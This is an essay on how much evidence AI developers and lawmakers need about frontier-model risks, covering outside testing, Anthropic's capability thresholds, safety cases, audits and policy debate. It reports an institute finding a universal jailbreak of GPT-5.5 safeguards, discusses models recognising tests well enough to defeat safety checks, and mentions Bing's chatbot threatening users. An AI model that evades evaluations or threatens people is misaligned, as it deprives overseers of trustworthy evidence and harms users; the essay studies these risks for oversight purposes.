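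OpenAI thus used a rule-out standard, although it judged the evidence itself. Once a developer assumes that a model is dangerous, the decision to release it depends on whether the safeguards work, and outsiders have found that hard to check. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that in April the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the safeguards on GPT-5.5's hacking abilities. Its experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak, one that defeats the safeguards in general. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem and had confirmed this in its own campaigns with outside testers. But AISI couldn't properly test the final version before OpenAI released it.

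AISI's finding therefore applied to safeguards that OpenAI had since changed. The public had only OpenAI's word that the released version was safe, though the finding doesn't show that it was unsafe. AISI could advise OpenAI but had no power to delay the release. Transformer argues that no developer should make this decision alone.

Outside testers may also lack full control over what they publish. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR (2026) access to the final model and its unedited written reasoning, which is more than most outsiders get. But OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post, so readers can't tell whether it would have appeared if the findings had been worse.

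### Anthropic's verdicts on Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 with a system card, which is a developer's account of a model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) uses CB-1 to mean the ability to help people make known chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2 to mean the ability to help them make new ones. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 abilities, and released it with the extra biological safeguards it already used for two other models.

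Anthropic concluded that Opus 5.5 does not have CB-2 abilities. The model differed only modestly from the earlier Claude Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. Anthropic argues that these weaknesses limit how well the model can replace scarce experts. This is a good argument for a group with no experts, but one with a few might be able to work around the weaknesses.

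Comparing each model with the last also becomes less reassuring over time. If every new model is 5% better than the one before, the model after ten steps is 63% better than the first, although no single step looks alarming. Anthropic therefore also needs to compare its models with a fixed standard.

Another threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research, since dangers could then grow faster than people can respond. Anthropic writes that Opus 5.5 is far from replacing its researchers. It uses the language of a rule-in standard when it adds that its internal measures "do not show a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration" in development.

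Anthropic used to rely more on tests that could rule out such abilities. According to the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, those tests no longer worked by February 2026, and Anthropic went ahead with a release based on a staff survey. In July, thezvi complained in *Claude Opus 5* that the tests of autonomy were still saturated and that Anthropic was relying on "vibes". Staff know which parts of their work a model can't do, but a staff survey is weak evidence about speed because people can badly misjudge how much AI speeds them up, as the developers in METR's first trial did.

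Anthropic adds that external testing gave results consistent with its verdict on AI research. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names two of the outside evaluators, Frontier Design and METR. METR (2026) reports that it had access to the model for ten business days, tested it on five tasks and did not try to verify whether Anthropic had complied with any threshold. METR was unpaid and wrote the first draft of its summary, which Anthropic could then edit. Its tests were about AI research, so they couldn't confirm the verdicts on chemical and biological weapons.

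### Has Anthropic crossed its research threshold?

In November, METR investigated in much more depth and estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores were improving 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Infobae, METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI but considered that figure very uncertain. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, it has raised the pace to about 1.7 times what it was (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). The same calculation gives 1.4 and 2.4 for the ends of the interval.

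The evidence therefore neither shows nor rules out a doubling due to AI. Anthropic has not crossed its threshold if the standard is that a doubling must be shown, but it should act as if it had if the standard is that a doubling must be ruled out.

Ajeya Cotra of METR reads the findings and Anthropic's policy as suggesting that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" has already been crossed, thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. But METR warned that the measure could exaggerate the speed-up, because it covers tasks that are easy to check and because progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

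Anthropic's September verdict may still have been reasonable. METR's estimate includes newer models that Anthropic had not released, and Infobae reports that Anthropic had estimated an acceleration of 1.7 times, from all causes, without them. But The Indian Express reports that one of the unreleased models had finished training in July. Developers use such models in their own research long before releasing them, so they also need to check their models against their thresholds between releases.

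Outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted this criticism in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That is a serious reason not to publish them, but it doesn't justify withholding them from a government institute that can keep them secret. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where the company stands against its policy.

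### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The argument is needed because even thorough tests don't show that a system is safe until someone explains why the results are reassuring. In Britain, operators of nuclear power stations and offshore oil platforms have to produce safety cases. The operator has the burden of proof, so a safety case falls under a rule-out standard.

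Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) resembles a safety case. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing harmful aims of their own. It supports this conclusion with eight main claims, and several of those with narrower ones. For example, it claims that its models are very unlikely to have severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It bases this on its experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to go wrong, an examination of the training it actually used, and tests of the models' behaviour. A critic can challenge any of these steps without disputing the whole conclusion.

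Several arguments for the same claim may share a weakness. Suppose each of three checks would miss a dangerous model 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three will miss it only 0.8% of the time. But if there is also a 5% chance that the model recognises tests well enough to defeat every check, the chance of missing it rises to almost 6% (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.008). A fourth check of the same kind would hardly help. One limitation Anthropic lists for its argument is that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

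In July, Anthropic assessed the alignment risk from Claude Opus 5 as "very low". By September its overall rating had risen to "low", which Anthropic attributed to greater uncertainty after incidents involving models in cybersecurity tests. Such ratings would be more useful with numbers attached, because a reader can't compare "low" with the maximum acceptable probability of a catastrophe.

People can also write a safety case without seriously looking for danger. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a safety case, but an official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared it had already assumed the aircraft was safe. Independent critics can reduce this risk. METR (2026) reviewed the unredacted version of Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to sabotage people's work,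 then reviewed a revised version and described the differences.

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to make a safety case before they continue training their most advanced models. A check before release comes too late if a model can cause harm while its developer is still training or testing it. But a safety case for further training is harder to make than one for release, because it concerns abilities that the model doesn't have yet. Someone also has to be able to reject the safety case, and if each developer judges its own, the requirement doesn't ensure that the argument is good.

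### Reporting standards and audits

Outsiders can't judge a safety case without knowing how the developer ran its tests. The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* lists the details they need for benchmarks of chemical and biological abilities. A developer should state the number of questions, the exact version of the model, the safeguards that were active, the uncertainty in the score and how well human experts did. It should also say which results would rule a dangerous ability in or out, what evidence would prove its conclusion wrong, and whether it set these criteria in advance. The standard also covers disagreements about the results and how long staff had to interpret them before release.

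Some of these details could help criminals. Under the standard, developers leave them out of the public report but show them to an independent institute, which then publishes a statement about what it saw. The standard covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer could follow it perfectly while describing a poor test, though readers could at least see that the test was poor.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts verify developers' safety claims, with deep access to confidential information. It describes four levels of assurance. At level 1, the best of current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At level 2, they have more access and rely on the company less. At level 4, they could rule out serious deception by the company. The paper recommends level 1 as a minimum for all developers of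 advanced AI and level 2 as the next goal for the leading ones. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at level 3 or 4.

This proposal would address several weaknesses in the checks on OpenAI and Anthropic. Companies could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Auditors would state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding would lapse when those conditions changed, so a test of old safeguards couldn't be used as evidence for new ones.

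Auditors who depend on a company for their income may hesitate to criticise it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties. They also propose a body to supervise auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, and might benefit from such a scheme.

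Illinois has an audit law for AI developers. How much evidence the public gets from a compulsory audit depends on what the auditors can see, who chooses them and what they have to check. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own policy has no grounds to object to a weak policy.

### How much evidence should a law require?

People who favour "evidence-based AI policy" worry that governments will impose costly rules because of dangers that turn out to be small or imaginary. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes several of them before arguing against them. Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz wanted no new kinds of regulation until researchers understood what risks AI adds to those of existing computer systems. Members of Congress opposed a Californian AI bill, saying there was little scientific evidence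 that advanced models would cause mass casualties. In 2024, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors took a milder position, asking for strong evidence of a risk before governments adopt "highly committal policy".

The 2025 laboratory trial gives this worry some support, because a government that relied only on biology scores could have badly overestimated how much the models helped novices.

Some supporters of evidence-based policy also want governments to help produce the evidence, for example by encouraging tests before release and protecting independent researchers from legal action. Some want governments to agree in advance which findings would trigger which rules. People could agree on those rules even if they disagree about whether a danger will appear. Medicine has an established system for grading how far each kind of evidence can be trusted, but AI has no accepted equivalent.

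Casper and colleagues reply that demanding strong evidence can prevent anyone from collecting it. Companies hold much of the information about AI risks and can choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for instance, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. They also warn that a lack of past accidents proves little, citing the space shuttle *Challenger*, which was destroyed on its tenth flight after nine successful ones. If the nine successful flights had been independent tests, they would have ruled out only failure rates above about 28%.

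Casper and colleagues base their main proposal on a distinction between rules about what developers may do and rules about how they do it. For example, a ban on an ingredient limits what a food company can sell, while a labelling rule makes it tell customers what is in the food. They accept that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but argue that it is also a reason to introduce rules that produce information, such as duties to register advanced models, assess their risks and report incidents. They list 15 such measures. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine and the United States one.

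They also compare calls for more evidence to the tobacco industry's long campaign to delay regulation, and point out that five of the 17 authors of the 2024 article had undisclosed ties to AI companies. Such ties are a reason to check an argument carefully, but they don't refute it. The tobacco comparison is also imperfect. Hiscott (2025), in *Smokescreen*, agrees with much of their case but notes that some AI company leaders openly warn about the risks. A cynic might say these warnings make the leaders look like the only people who can manage those risks.

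Both sides want more testing and disclosure, so they are closer than their rhetoric suggests. The amount of evidence a rule needs should depend on what it costs and how much harm it would prevent. Suppose a reporting rule costs $5 million and would prevent $100 million of harm if a suspected danger is real. The rule is worth having if the probability of the danger is above 5%. A ban that costs $500 million and would prevent $1 billion of harm is worth having only if the probability is above 50%. Casper and colleagues are right that reporting rules need less evidence than bans, but they may underestimate the cost of some of their 15 measures. Registering a model is cheap, but a thorough outside assessment of every advanced model would not be. They also leave open what a government should do about a danger that might arrive before the evidence does.

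### Trials between releases

Better evidence may arrive too late because developers release models faster than researchers can run trials of them with people. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the novice trial, notes in a post for METR that four new leading models came out while the trial was running. A company usually has only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so a trial of every model before release isn't practical.

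Righetti suggests running large trials about twice a year and using benchmarks to test each model in between. The trials would show how far high benchmark scores translate into real help for novices. He thinks money is a smaller obstacle than finding people who can run such studies. The novice trial cost $1.9 million, less than one leading set of biology questions cost, but it took four people more than a year. Adding another model to a trial costs relatively little once researchers have recruited the participants.

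He also wants companies to build safeguards before a trial shows that they need them. Filters that block dangerous biological requests can take months to develop, and early versions often also block harmless scientific questions. A company that waits for proof of danger would have to delay its product or rely on untested filters. Companies should decide beforehand which trial results would require them to put the safeguards into use. This combines the two standards sensibly, because a company can start preparing when it can no longer rule out a danger and save the most expensive restrictions for stronger evidence.

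Righetti limits his proposal to releases that a company can at least partly reverse. If a trial reveals a danger in a model that runs on the company's own computers, the company can tighten the safeguards. A few months of extra risk before then may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. If the trials are too small, detecting the danger could take longer. If each trial has only a 50% chance of detecting it, two in a row would miss it 25% of the time, so it could go unnoticed for a year.

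Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, anyone can keep a copy and remove the safeguards. Discovering a danger in a trial six months later can't undo that, so the company needs to rule out serious danger before publishing the weights. Even if the company keeps control of the model, tightening the safeguards can't take back instructions the model has already given someone.
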